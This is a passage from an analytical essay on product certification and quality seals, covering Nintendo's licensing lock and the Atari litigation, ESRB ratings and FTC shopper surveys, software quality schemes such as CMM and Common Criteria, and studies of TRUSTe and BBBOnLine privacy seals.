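Nintendo had another reason to want a lock, which was that it could earn more from keen players than from casual ones. Lunney illustrates this with made-up numbers. Suppose a console costs $100 to make and sell, and 8 million people would buy one at that price. If anybody could make cartridges, Nintendo would have to earn its profit on the console. Its most profitable price would be $300, at which 4 million people would buy, for a profit of $800 million. But if only Nintendo can supply cartridges, it can sell the console at cost and add $20 to the price of each game. It then earns $400 from a keen player who buys 20 games and $40 from a casual player who buys two. If the number of games people buy exactly matches how much they value the system, Nintendo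 makes $1.52 billion.

Lunney does not expect real players to match the assumption, but the closer they come to it, the more Nintendo earns. The plan fails if rivals can sell cartridges for $10, so Nintendo needed the chip to keep them out, and would have wanted one even if nobody had ever made a bad game. The pricing also benefited players, because a cheap console let more of them try the system before paying much.

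Lunney also questions why the seal had to be compulsory. Nintendo could have let anyone publish for the NES and reserved its trademark for the games it approved. If players valued that approval, they would have paid more for approved games, and publishers would have sought it. Lunney considers the possible reply that players who bought a few bad unapproved games might blame the console and give up on it, but answers that Nintendo could have told the public which games it had approved.

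The reply is stronger than Lunney allows. In 1983 cheap, bad games took sales from good publishers as well as careless ones, and a label would not have kept those games out of the shops. That is a reason for some control over which games are sold, and perhaps for limiting the number of copies, but not for keeping a good game off rival consoles for two years. That condition made the rivals' libraries worse without improving Nintendo's.

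Nintendo therefore had conflicting incentives as a certifier. Like the insurers behind UL, it stood to lose money if it approved bad games, because they could put people off the console. But it also earned money on every cartridge, good or bad, and its own games competed with the ones it was judging.

### Atari Games v. Nintendo and the antitrust cases

The main legal challenge came from Atari Games, the parent of Tengen and formerly the arcade business of the old Atari. The console business had become a separate company, Atari Corporation, which also sued Nintendo.

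Atari Games began trying to copy the lock in 1986, according to the Federal Circuit's *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc* (1992). Its engineers monitored the signals between the chips, then peeled the chips layer by layer and studied them under a microscope, but could not work out the code. In December 1987 the company took a licence. Early the next year its lawyer obtained a copy of the 10NES program from the US Copyright Office by falsely claiming that Nintendo was suing Atari and that Atari needed the program for the case. Atari's engineers used the copy to correct their own transcription, then built a chip called Rabbit that produced the same signals.

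In December 1988 Atari Games began to sell its own NES cartridges and sued Nintendo for $100 million, claiming that it had unfairly monopolised the market (Los Angeles Times' *Atari Games Sues Nintendo for $100 Million* (1988)). Nintendo countersued. In March 1989 the trial judge, relying on four of the licence terms, stopped Nintendo from bringing patent suits against shops that sold Atari's cartridges. Nintendo also controlled access to the market through shops, so the threat of lawsuits could have kept an unlicensed game off the shelves even after its maker had bypassed the chip. The judge later ordered Atari to stop using Nintendo's program, and the Federal Circuit upheld that order in September 1992.

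The appeals court held that copying a program to find out how it works can be fair use under copyright law. But Atari could not rely on this, because it had obtained its copy by lying. Because of Atari's conduct, the court also refused to hear its complaint that Nintendo was misusing its copyright. Atari had dropped its antitrust appeal. The decision therefore did not settle whether Nintendo's licence terms were lawful, or address whether they improved games. It upheld only a preliminary order, and the companies settled in 1994.

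The antitrust cases did little to change the licensing system directly. Atari Corporation lost its case. A separate FTC case alleged that Nintendo fixed prices with retailers, and did not address who could publish games. Nintendo settled it without admitting wrongdoing, paying $5 million in legal costs and sending $5 coupons to past customers, but it began to relax its licences to avoid further accusations of monopoly.

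Competition from Sega pushed Nintendo to loosen its licensing terms. Sega released the Genesis in the United States in 1989, and publishers such as Electronic Arts, unhappy with Nintendo's conditions, supported it. By 1993, Nintendo had dropped its limit of five games a year per publisher. Sega also had a lock on its console and made its licensees' cartridges, so publishers still had to go through a console maker, but they could now choose between two, which left Nintendo less room to be strict.

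### Easier entry, from the Wii to the Switch 2

Nintendo's later consoles had many more weak games. Nintendo Life singles out the Wii, released in 2006, which sold so well that it attracted a flood of quick, cheap titles. Digital stores then removed the cost of making and shipping cartridges, and small studios could publish their own games. By 2019 the site described a deluge on the Switch's online store. It also found boxed "games" in British shops that contained only a download code. In its view, Nintendo was by then unlikely to refuse any game that was not completely broken.

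The Wii also had a flood of bad games, yet it was the best-selling home console of its generation, which suggests that bad games alone were not enough to cause the 1983 crash. The Wii's reputation suffered, and good games may have been harder to find, but sales did not collapse. The most likely difference is who held the unsold stock. In 1983 shops had shelves full of cartridges that bankrupt publishers would not take back. A bad game on a digital store takes up no shelf space, and nobody has to sell off copies for $5 to recover the cost of making them. This supports the view that Nintendo's limits on production and returns did more than its seal to prevent another crash.

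Console makers still control what runs on their systems. *Walled Gardens*, published in the *Stanford Technology Law Review* in 2025, cites a federal appeals court's description of the Xbox, Switch and PlayStation as walled gardens, or closed systems. Nintendo still tells customers, including Switch 2 owners, that its seal on an accessory means Nintendo has licensed it. Console makers now mostly check whether a product works, whether its maker has agreed to their terms and whether it has an age rating. Players can read reviews to find out whether a game is good. Web browser owners have similar power over website certificates and can shut out products they have not approved.

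### The ESRB and how it rates games

The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) deals with a different problem, whether a game is suitable for a child. The games industry's trade association founded it in 1994, after Senate hearings on violence in video games. Sales were not collapsing. Like the website seal TRUSTe, the board was the industry's alternative to regulation. Game Developer's *This Game Is Not Yet Rated* reports a common view that the industry might face government intervention without a reputable rating process.

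An ESRB rating also differs from a seal of quality because it describes a game instead of passing or failing it. The board puts each game in an age category, such as E for everyone or M for players 17 and over, and lists content such as violence or gambling. A wrong rating is much easier to prove than a wrong verdict on quality, because parents can check whether a game contains blood but may disagree about whether it is fun.

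According to the ESRB's *Ratings Process*, the publisher of a boxed game fills in a questionnaire and sends a video that shows typical play and the most extreme content. At least three trained raters watch the video and recommend a rating. Staff compare it with the ratings of similar games and may adjust it. The publisher can accept the rating, or remove content and submit the game again to seek a lower one.

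The ESRB's raters do not play a game before rating it. The board's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes that many games take 50 hours or more to finish and that players can take very different routes through them. The board keeps the raters' names secret and bars them from having ties to the industry. According to a documentary summarised by the UBC Allard School of Law, a rating usually takes 45 minutes. Game Developer reported that a team of six rated up to 150 games a month before the holidays. With three raters per game, each person would rate up to 75 games a month, or three or four every working day.

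Raters who spend 45 minutes on a game depend on the publisher to show them the right material. The risk became obvious in 2005, when players found a way to unlock a sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* that the developer, Rockstar Games, had disabled but left on the disc. After Rockstar settled with the FTC, the ESRB raised its maximum fine for hiding content to $1 million and said that repeat offenders could lose its rating service, as Cheat Code Central reported. Publishers now also have to disclose locked content that could affect the rating.

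The board tests many boxed games after release, and some of the millions of people who play a popular game look for hidden scenes, so a publisher that conceals something has a good chance of being caught. Strausz's assumption that buyers soon discover a false certificate is therefore more realistic for games than for wiring.

Losing a rating would hurt a publisher more than most fines. Ratings are voluntary in law, but every console maker and most large retailers require them. A publisher without one could still sell computer games online, but not console games or through most large shops. Publishers also cannot switch to a more lenient board, because the console makers would not accept its ratings.

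Digital games go through a quicker process, in which the developer answers a questionnaire and a program assigns the rating from the answers. No rater sees the game before release, so the system relies even more on honest answers and later checks. The board can test the game after release and correct the rating in the online store, which is much easier than correcting a printed box. Rating bodies from several countries set up the International Age Rating Coalition in 2013 to run the process, which has since spread widely. Nintendo's online store and Google Play adopted the coalition's ratings in 2015, and PlayStation's store did so in 2018. *Fortnite* began to use them for its games in 2025, and regulators in Indonesia and Saudi Arabia joined in 2026.

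### What the undercover shoppers found

A rating protects a child only if somebody acts on it. The FTC began to test whether shops enforced the ratings after the 1999 Columbine school shooting drew attention to how easily children could get violent entertainment, according to the Entertainment Merchants Association's *FTC Survey*. It sent unaccompanied children aged 13 to 16 to try to buy M-rated games.

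| Survey | Children who could buy an M-rated game |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% |
| 2003 | 69% |
| 2005–06 | 42% |
| 2008 | 20% |
| 2009 | 20% |
| 2010–11 | 13% |
| 2012 | 13% |

The improvement is real but a little smaller than it looks, because the sample changed. According to the FTC, 306 of the 406 shops in the 2005–06 survey belonged to national chains, and the rest were local or regional sellers. Children succeeded in 35% of the chain shops and 63% of the others. The 2010–11 figure comes from six big chains, so the fairest comparison is with the 35%, which still means the chains cut their failure rate by almost two thirds in five years. These surveys don't show how small shops were doing by then.

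Several things changed at about the same time. Sales assistants asked only 15% of the shoppers their age in the 2000 survey, but half of them by 2005–06. In 2006 the ESRB and leading retailers set up a council whose members must undergo undercover checks twice a year, according to the FTC's *Marketing Violent Entertainment to Children* (2009). The FTC was also publishing its results, and from about 2008 it named the chains, which retailers presumably disliked.

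The FTC found that in 2012 children could buy 13% of the M-rated games they tried to buy, compared with 24% of tickets to R-rated films, 30% of R-rated DVDs and 47% of music albums with a parental warning. Target refused all 37 children who tried to buy a game but sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of those who asked, even though the FTC tested and published results for both. A strict company culture or fear of the FTC would have affected DVDs as well as games, so the difference probably came from how shops handled games, and the council's regular checks are a good candidate.

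These surveys measured whether shops enforced the ratings, not whether the ratings were accurate. In 2006 the FTC was planning to ask parents whether they agreed with the ratings of games they knew, which would have come closer to testing accuracy. The ESRB cites a 2025 poll in which 83% of parents of players knew about the ratings and 77% of parents regularly checked them, but parents can rely on a rating without knowing whether it is accurate.

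The industry achieved its main goal of avoiding legal limits. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down, on free-speech grounds, a California law that banned the sale of violent games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion cited the FTC's surveys, which began as a criticism of the industry, as evidence that the rating system "does much to ensure that minors cannot purchase seriously violent games".

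The FTC's latest published survey of game shops dates from 2012, and the ESRB was still citing it in 2026 to claim that shops turn away 87% of children. Many players have since moved to digital stores, where no shop assistant asks a child's age. Keeping a child from downloading an M-rated game depends on parents switching on the console makers' controls, and the FTC's undercover shoppers never tested that.

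## Software quality marks, 1985–2010

Business software had no equivalent of Nintendo's lock chip, so anyone could sell a program for an office computer. Buyers had been unhappy with software since long before the video-game crash. In the 1960s computers became powerful enough to run complex programs, and methods that had worked for small programs failed on large ones. Some big projects collapsed, and most of the others finished late, over budget and short of what customers had expected. People called this the "software crisis", and it was still going on when Ludewig described it in *Software und Qualitätssicherung* (1987).

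Complaints from large buyers, many of them in government, were the most direct cause of the software quality schemes introduced from the mid-1980s on. In Britain, the high cost of poor software led the Department of Trade and Industry to commission studies in the late 1980s, and these led to a certification scheme called TickIT in 1990, according to *Current Approaches To Software Quality Assurance Within The United Kingdom* (Davis, Thompson and Smith, 1993). In the United States, the Defense Department wanted a way to judge its software contractors, so it funded the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which developed the Capability Maturity Model (CMM). The software crisis was not a market collapse, because customers complained but kept buying. The slump in home computers from the middle of 1984 was closer to one, but the quality schemes were mainly for business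 and government software.

Software is also unusually hard to certify. Ludewig points out that a program can work at 999 and 1001 but crash at 1000, so a tester cannot assume that nearby inputs will behave alike. Testing every input is rarely possible. A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer checking a billion per second would need almost 600 years.

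Software can be copied almost perfectly, so it does not need factory inspections like those of Underwriters Laboratories. The danger comes with the next version, which is partly a new product.

### Testing the product

In Germany, a software quality association awarded a mark to software that passed a product test under rules called RAL-GZ 901. RAL recognises such associations in many trades. It says its general rules require holders of a mark to check their own goods and accept outside checks, and allow the association to withdraw the mark.

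The test standard was DIN 66285, which covered application programs and utilities but not safety systems or software built into machines. Bächle (1996) describes its requirements in *Anforderungen an das Qualitätsmanagement der Softwareentwicklung*. The maker had to supply a product description that set out what the program did, its limits, and the equipment and knowledge a user needed. The examiner based the test on this description. The manual had to be complete and free of errors and contradictions. The program had to perform its stated functions correctly and remain under the user's control even with wrong input or at maximum load. Clear messages and an undo function were recommended but not required.

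Philipp (1999), in *Software-Zertifizierung nach IDW PS 880*, calls this a "brochure test" because the examiner compared the program with the maker's claims. A program had to handle as many customer records as its maker promised, whether 50 or 500. The test did not cover security technology or data protection. Philipp adds that reliability counted only if the description mentioned it, but Bächle lists it among the compulsory requirements.

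Philipp worked at the accounting firm KPMG and favoured a rival certificate from the German institute of auditors, but that certificate did fix one weakness of the brochure test: auditors checked business software against the legal rules for bookkeeping instead of the maker's promises. They could reuse many of the maker's tests but also had to run new ones, including some with faulty data, and had to refuse a certificate if the documentation was missing or inadequate.

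The auditors' certificate also had no seal. The institute banned short certificates because readers might misinterpret them, and the maker could not use the auditor's name in advertising. Customers who wanted the result had to ask for the full report. Some still wrongly believed that they did not have to check certified software in use, although the auditor had assumed they would set it up properly.

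### Assessing the producer

An assessor can instead examine how a company develops software and infer that its products are probably good. The main standard for this was ISO 9001, published in 1987, which covers quality management in any industry. TickIT began because, according to its successor scheme TickITplus, ISO 9001 worked well for manufacturing but less well for software. TickIT gave companies guidance on applying the standard to software and a way to gain a certificate.

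*Quality Management in the Development, Supply and Maintenance of Software* (Mandl, 1994) lists what the software guidelines to ISO 9001 required of a supplier. The supplier had to have a quality policy, clear responsibilities for staff, and a manager with the authority to enforce the rules. It also had to carry out internal audits, keep records, correct problems by a set procedure, and choose subcontractors for their ability to meet requirements. An assessor could check all of this without running any of the supplier's programs.

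An ISO 9001 certificate shows only that a company, or a defined part of one, is capable of good work. A large firm could therefore certify one department, and a buyer had to read the certificate closely to find out which. As Bächle notes, the standard does not define the quality of a product. ISO/IEC 42001 now applies the same approach to AI management.

Hill (1994), in *How To Get ISO9000/TickIT Certification Right First Time*, reports from the certifier DNV that a substantial number of companies failed their first TickIT audit. They could correct the problems and try again, so a buyer could not tell from a certificate how many attempts it had taken.

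The companies' motives also raised doubts. Bächle cites a survey in which software firms mostly sought certification for a competitive advantage and gave little weight to solving quality problems, partly because they thought they already met most of the requirements. If they were right, the certificate could still help buyers find them, even though it improved nothing. The Independent reported that some of the most prominent US companies campaigned against an international standard based on the British model.

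The CMM used grades instead of a pass mark. At level 1 a company worked ad hoc, and at level 2 it used repeatable processes. Level 3 required written standards and compulsory training, level 4 added measurement, and level 5 added continuous improvement. Assessors examined "key process areas" for each level, such as how a company controlled the versions of its software, and the company had to satisfy most of them to move up. A newer version, the CMMI, replaced the CMM in 2002.

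### Common Criteria and the Windows 2000 evaluation

Security evaluation combined a product test with some checks on the producer. The Common Criteria became an international standard in 1999 and replaced schemes such as the American "Orange Book", which had sorted computer systems into security classes from D up to A.

A vendor began by writing a security target, a document that named the exact product and version, the threats it should resist and the security functions it offered. The vendor could choose to base the target on a protection profile, a list of requirements for a type of product. *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2004) explains that profiles took independent groups a lot of time and effort to write, and that they caught on less than the scheme's founders had probably expected.

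The vendor also chose an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. *Windows 2000 declared secure* (Shapiro, 2002) explains that the level indicates how thoroughly evaluators check the vendor's claims, while the target or the profile specifies the security functions. A product with few security functions could earn a high level if evaluators checked those few very carefully. The scheme combined the auditee-pays model with a form of accreditation. The vendor hired and paid an approved laboratory, and a government body reviewed the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate.

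In October 2002 Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had reached EAL4. At this level, evaluators study design documents and part of the source code, run tests and look for weaknesses that an attacker with limited skill and resources could exploit. Microsoft promoted the result heavily, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003).

The evaluators had measured Windows mainly against the Controlled Access Protection Profile, so METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security* recommends writing the result as "CAPP/EAL4". The profile covered functions such as logging in, controlling who can open a file and recording what users do. It assumed that users were well managed and not hostile, and it was meant to stop accidental or casual attempts to break the rules. Those assumptions fit an office network whose users are reasonably trustworthy, but not a computer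 that strangers can reach over the internet.

The certificate was therefore good evidence that the login, file-access and logging functions worked as Microsoft had described them, but little evidence that Windows could withstand a skilled attacker. Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, concluded in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that Microsoft had spent millions of dollars proving that Windows met an inadequate set of requirements. He attributed the profile's phrase "moderate level of risk" to a kind of "grade inflation" among people who feared that buyers would think real assurance was impossibly difficult.

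The result also applied only to exact versions. Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* lists three editions of Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one particular fix. Customers were plainly better off installing later security patches than keeping the certified system with its known flaws, but once they did, they no longer had the system that the laboratory had examined.

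Between 1 and 12 December 2002, Microsoft issued two "critical" security bulletins and one "important" one, according to construx (2002), *Understanding the Windows EAL4 rating*, a comment on the news site LWN. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP that Microsoft had patched the month before. These flaws show that buyers could learn little from the certificate about the risk of a break-in, which is what most people would want to know. They don't prove that the laboratory did its work badly, because EAL4 does not promise that a product has no flaws.

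### Did certified processes produce fewer defects?

The best evidence on process certification comes from studies of the CMM. The most detailed, Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter's *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, followed one company for twenty years as it built an inventory system of 7.7 million lines of code. Outside teams assessed the company, which rose from level 1 to level 5 but briefly fell from level 3 to level 2 on the way. The data covered 6,190 defects that testers found during development and 1,355 that users found later.

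The study estimated the probability that a defect, once found, was severe, meaning that it crashed the system or stopped an important function. For an average project, one extra CMM level reduced this probability by about 3 percentage points during development and 14 points in use. The gains were concentrated in difficult projects.

| Type of project | Severe share of development defects, level 1 | Severe share, level 5 |
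|---|---|---|
| Less complex | 61% | 60% |
| More complex | 66% | 45% |
| Large | 69% | 44% |
| Clear requirements | 64% | 47% |

When the customer's requirements were vague, a higher level made little difference to the severity of development defects. This makes sense, because programmers cannot learn what a customer wants from a careful process if the customer has not worked it out.

The design is strong in some ways, since the same firm wrote the whole system in one programming language, and both the developer and the customer reviewed the severity ratings. But the statistical model had no term for time, and tools and testing may have improved over the twenty years for reasons unrelated to the CMM. The study also followed one firm as it improved, so it doesn't show whether a level 5 firm is better than a different firm at level 2, which is what a buyer needs to know.

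Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000), in *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, had already examined 30 products from one large IT firm. They found that higher maturity went with better quality but took more work, and that the savings from fewer defects outweighed the extra effort. The two studies may well concern the same firm, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

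Agrawal and Chari studied 37 level 5 projects at four organisations. Most of the factors that researchers had expected to affect effort, quality and development time mattered less at these firms. The study did not include less mature firms, so it could not compare their defects with those of level 5 firms.

*Climbing the SEI CMM Makes a Difference on Software Projects* (Rifkin, 2001) reports a much larger effect. In the median case, a typical business program could save 75% of its development costs and avoid 75% of its errors by moving from level 1 to level 2. The figures came from the Software Engineering Institute, which had created the CMM, and savings that large would be surprising from moving up one level on a five-level scale.

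By contrast, the computer maker Hewlett-Packard had less success with severe defects than with defects overall. Harter and colleagues report that the company aimed to cut both its overall defect rate and its number of serious defects tenfold in five years. After nine years, it had cut the overall rate by a factor of six but serious defects by a factor of only 2.5. This was not a test of the CMM, but it suggests that better processes do not always remove the worst defects first.

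The CMM probably helped firms that took it seriously, especially on large projects. It is much less clear whether certificates helped buyers pick those firms, because a firm could obtain one without changing how its programmers worked.

### Discipline for suppliers and help for buyers

Defenders could reasonably reply that these schemes made suppliers do things that poor suppliers skipped. A firm under assessment had to write down its procedures, train its staff and keep records, and outsiders checked that it did. The company that Harter and colleagues studied fell to level 2 in one assessment, which suggests that assessors did not automatically pass a regular customer.

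The schemes also suited large buyers. Testing a supplier's software thoroughly was expensive, and Mandl considered it much cheaper to choose a certified supplier. A certified company also had to select its own suppliers for their ability to meet requirements, so it tended to ask them for certificates too, an effect Mandl compared to a snowball. This explains why certification spread, but it would have spread in the same way if the certificates had carried no information. Mandl took it as obvious that a supplier with a certified system is trustworthy, but that claim needed evidence.

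Government purchasing was a major reason the Common Criteria mattered to vendors. From July 2002, American policy required agencies buying off-the-shelf security products for national-security systems to choose evaluated ones. According to DMXzone's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Certification*, government bodies increasingly made certification a key criterion in calls for bids, and it was becoming important in finance and healthcare. Vendors seeking those contracts needed a certificate, regardless of what their security targets contained.

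*On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* answers the critics by arguing that people overstate what an assurance level means, which is a fair defence of the evaluators. A specialist at a defence ministry could read the security target and decide whether it matched the ministry's needs, but most buyers saw only the words "Common Criteria certified" and would not have known that Microsoft had chosen the requirements. Companies later had the same freedom over scope in SOC 2 security audits.

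From about 2009 the American scheme began to restrict this freedom. It moved away from the assurance levels and towards government-approved protection profiles for each type of product, and the vendor's security target had to follow the relevant profile.

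## Privacy and security seals on websites, 1996–2014

People shopping online had to decide for themselves whether to trust a site, whereas a government department could refuse to buy software that lacked a certificate. From the late 1990s, some sites displayed logos to help visitors decide. A privacy seal meant that an outside body had reviewed how the site handled personal data. A security seal, such as "Hacker Safe", meant that a company had scanned the site for weaknesses. Browsers check sites' encryption certificates but never checked for these seals, so a seal could affect a site's business only by persuading visitors.

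### An alternative to regulation

The FTC had been studying online privacy since 1995. CommerceNet, an industry consortium, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, began planning a seal in 1996 and launched TRUSTe in June 1997. A year later the FTC published a survey of more than 1,400 sites. In its general sample of American commercial sites, 92% collected personal information but only 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it. The FTC concluded that voluntary efforts had "fallen short of what is needed to protect consumers". It asked Congress for a law on children's data, and Congress passed one four months later.

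In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission gave the industry more time to regulate its own use of adults' data, but it also showed Congress a model law to use if the industry failed, according to its staff report *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999). Companies reacted quickly. A coalition called the Online Privacy Alliance published guidelines in June 1998, and TRUSTe rewrote its licence in December to follow them. In March 1999 a second privacy seal was launched by BBBOnLine, a subsidiary of the Council of Better Business Bureaus, whose bureaus handle complaints about local firms.

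In July 1999 the FTC decided to keep holding off on legislation. According to its announcement, Commissioner Orson Swindle wrote that "no legislative action is necessary at this time". The evidence was mixed. In a survey of busy sites, 66% now disclosed something about their practices, but only 10% covered all four of the FTC's principles: telling people what information a site collected, giving them a choice about its use, letting them see it and keeping it secure. Chalmers pointed out in a trade report that the funders of the two surveys the FTC relied on included the Online Privacy Alliance, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine.

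Ten months later, the FTC changed its mind and voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a general privacy law. Its report *Privacy Online* (2000) found that 8% of a random sample of busy sites had a privacy seal, as did 45% of the most popular sites. Congress did not pass such a law in the years that followed, and a White House proposal in 2015 still relied heavily on industry codes of conduct (Listokin, *Industry Self-Regulation of Consumer Data Privacy and Security*, 2015).

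The dot-com crash could not have caused the privacy seals, which came first. When internet companies' shares began to collapse in March 2000, TRUSTe was almost three years old and BBBOnLine's privacy seal was a year old. The online market was growing rather than collapsing when the seals appeared, with sales tripling from about $3 billion in 1997 to about $9 billion in 1998. But shoppers' privacy worries lost websites as much as $2.8 billion in sales in 1999, according to one estimate that the FTC cited, so websites had a commercial reason to reassure people as well as a political one.

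### What the privacy seals certified

At first TRUSTe required only that a site have a privacy policy, according to Edelman. Its December 1998 licence added standards for all four of the FTC's principles. A site mostly assessed itself, and TRUSTe reviewed its privacy statement. Afterwards TRUSTe planted traceable records in the site's database to check whether the site honoured removal requests. It could also send in an auditing firm if it suspected a breach, and visitors could complain to it. By July 1999 TRUSTe had more than 500 licensees.

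BBBOnLine required more of applicants. They had to belong to their local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, then fill in a questionnaire, meet about three dozen rules on their privacy policy and practices, and agree to take part in a dispute process. Approval was slow, and BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants. It had issued only 631 privacy seals by the time of Edelman's study.

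Both programmes used the auditee-pays model, with annual fees of up to $7,999 at TRUSTe and $7,000 at BBBOnLine. Neither took responsibility for errors. BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings, and TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications, even though the seal was meant to encourage that reliance.

TRUSTe almost never took a seal away. Edelman found only two revocations in ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change its practices or undergo an on-site audit. It eventually expelled Gratis Internet, which offered "free" gifts, but it had found nothing wrong when it investigated complaints about the company in 2004. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the names, addresses and phone numbers of 7.2 million users, although its privacy policy promised not to.

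Some of TRUSTe's founders were disappointed too. Esther Dyson, a co-founder, called it "a little too corporate" and said it lacked the "moral courage" to criticise violations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation told the FTC in 1999 that it was time to move away from strict self-regulation.

### Edelman's test of the seals

Edelman drafted a study of the privacy seals in 2006 and published the final version in 2009. For an independent measure of quality, the study used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that warned people about unsafe websites and tested them with robots. One robot gave each web form a fresh email address and counted the messages that arrived. Another downloaded every program it found, installed each one on a separate virtual computer and looked for spyware. Others checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

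Edelman checked more than 500,000 of the most visited sites in a large American internet provider's records against the seal programmes' member lists.

| Group of sites | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

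Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it, but TRUSTe had certified 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites and 0.17% of the trustworthy ones. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 924 certified sites, 50 were untrustworthy, so the true rate is very probably between 4% and 7%, which is above the rate for uncertified sites. Still, about 95% of the certified sites were trustworthy, so a shopper who avoided them all would have missed many good ones.

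Edelman controlled for traffic, because popular sites might be both safer and more eager to have a seal, and then for whether an address ended in .com or .org. The TRUSTe seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness. Sites with downloads and sign-up forms also have more ways to fail automated tests than simple pages do. When Edelman looked only at sites with such features, the association was between half and two thirds as strong as before, but still statistically significant. Some of the original gap therefore probably came from the type of site that bought a seal.

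BBBOnLine did better, which Edelman credits to its detailed checks, but the evidence is thin. Edelman found three untrustworthy sites among its 287 members, compared with about seven expected at the average rate for other sites. None of the regression results for BBBOnLine was statistically significant. The published coefficient for complex sites is negative, but the minus sign is probably a misprint, because Edelman writes that the good result held for those sites.

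BBBOnLine's privacy seal was the stricter of the two privacy seals, but it failed commercially. BBBOnLine closed the programme to new applicants before Edelman's study came out, apparently because so few sites had joined. BBBOnLine's separate Reliability seal had some fifty thousand members, but each got less scrutiny, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy seal's holders.

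TRUSTe's membership seems to have got worse with time, as Edelman's theory of slow-learning buyers predicted. Using old copies of its member list, Edelman found no untrustworthy sites among the 28 members in January 1998. Untrustworthy sites made up 1.8% of the 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. These lists include members outside the sample of popular sites, which may be why the last figure is below 5.4%. The trend is less certain than the main comparison because Edelman judged the old members by how they behaved in 2006, so bad sites that had closed by then may not have counted against the earlier lists.

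One serious objection to the study is that Edelman sat, as he disclosed, on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, whose ratings the study used to judge sites. SiteAdvisor offered its own judgments about which sites were safe, so it could gain from evidence that a better-known seal was unreliable. Robots did the scoring, which left Edelman little room to favour one side, but the choice of SiteAdvisor's ratings still mattered.

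The other objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how much email a site sent, so a site could send hundreds of messages a week and keep the seal. Edelman replies that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. That is a fair point about whether shoppers benefited, but it does not show that TRUSTe misapplied its own rules.

Studies of privacy itself do not support the seal either. LaRose and Rifon, whom Edelman cites, scored 200 sites by hand and found that certified sites' policies allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified sites. According to Listokin, Miyazaki and Krishnamurthy compared 60 sites and found that TRUSTe certification did not improve privacy policies.

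Listokin later tested about 10,000 of the busiest sites, using an index of trustworthiness and records of data breaches. Certified sites initially looked more trustworthy but also more likely to have suffered a breach, and much of the difference came from their size. Listokin then matched sites that joined TRUSTe between 2007 and 2015 with similar sites that did not. Relative to the others, the sites that joined became almost 5% less likely to be rated trustworthy. A second comparison, of sites that had the seal throughout, did not show this, and the existing measures of online privacy barely agreed with one another. The evidence that the seal did little good is therefore somewhat better than the evidence that it did harm, which is weak.

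### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) answered the first draft of Edelman's study on its blog. It called its process rigorous, saying that on average 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. It added that SiteAdvisor sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, whereas TRUSTe would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy".

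The 12% failure rate does not refute Edelman's finding, because the seal misleads visitors whether or not the rejected sites were untrustworthy. If 100 sites apply, 12 fail, and 5.4% of the other 88 are untrustworthy, about five untrustworthy sites receive a seal. If all 12 failures were also untrustworthy, then 17 of the 100 applicants were, almost seven times the rate among uncertified sites. TRUSTe would then have caught most of the untrustworthy applicants, but so many had applied that its members were still less trustworthy than average. If the 12 failed for reasons unrelated to trustworthiness, TRUSTe's process did not screen for it at all.

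TRUSTe's second claim was that every member had to improve something. If so, the programme may have made many sites better than they would otherwise have been. Carolyn Hodge, writing on TRUSTe's behalf, said that Edelman's job was to weed out bad companies and TRUSTe's was to make companies change. Making companies change is a reasonable aim for a consultant, but a visitor who sees a seal wants to know how the site compares with others, and a bad site that has improved a little may still be worse than most.

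TRUSTe and Edelman also argued about four sites that Edelman had named as certified. They included Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was often installed without users' consent, and Maxmoolah, which generated 485 emails a week to a single test address. TRUSTe replied that both had left the programme. Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Direct Revenue had held the seal for at least eight months and Maxmoolah for more than thirteen, and that their practices had been bad all along. TRUSTe said the third site, FunWebProducts, had never had a seal and was on its public member list by mistake. Edelman found that some sites listed by mistake had been there for 17 months or longer, so visitors could not rely even on the list. The fourth, Webhancer, kept its seal while TRUSTe prepared to examine its software under a new programme.

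### How the scanning seals worked

Security seals were a commercial product with no regulator behind them. McAfee, the antivirus company, bought the firm that sold the "Hacker Safe" seal and renamed it McAfee SECURE. *Clubbing Seals* (Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, 2014) is the most thorough study of the market and covers ten providers.

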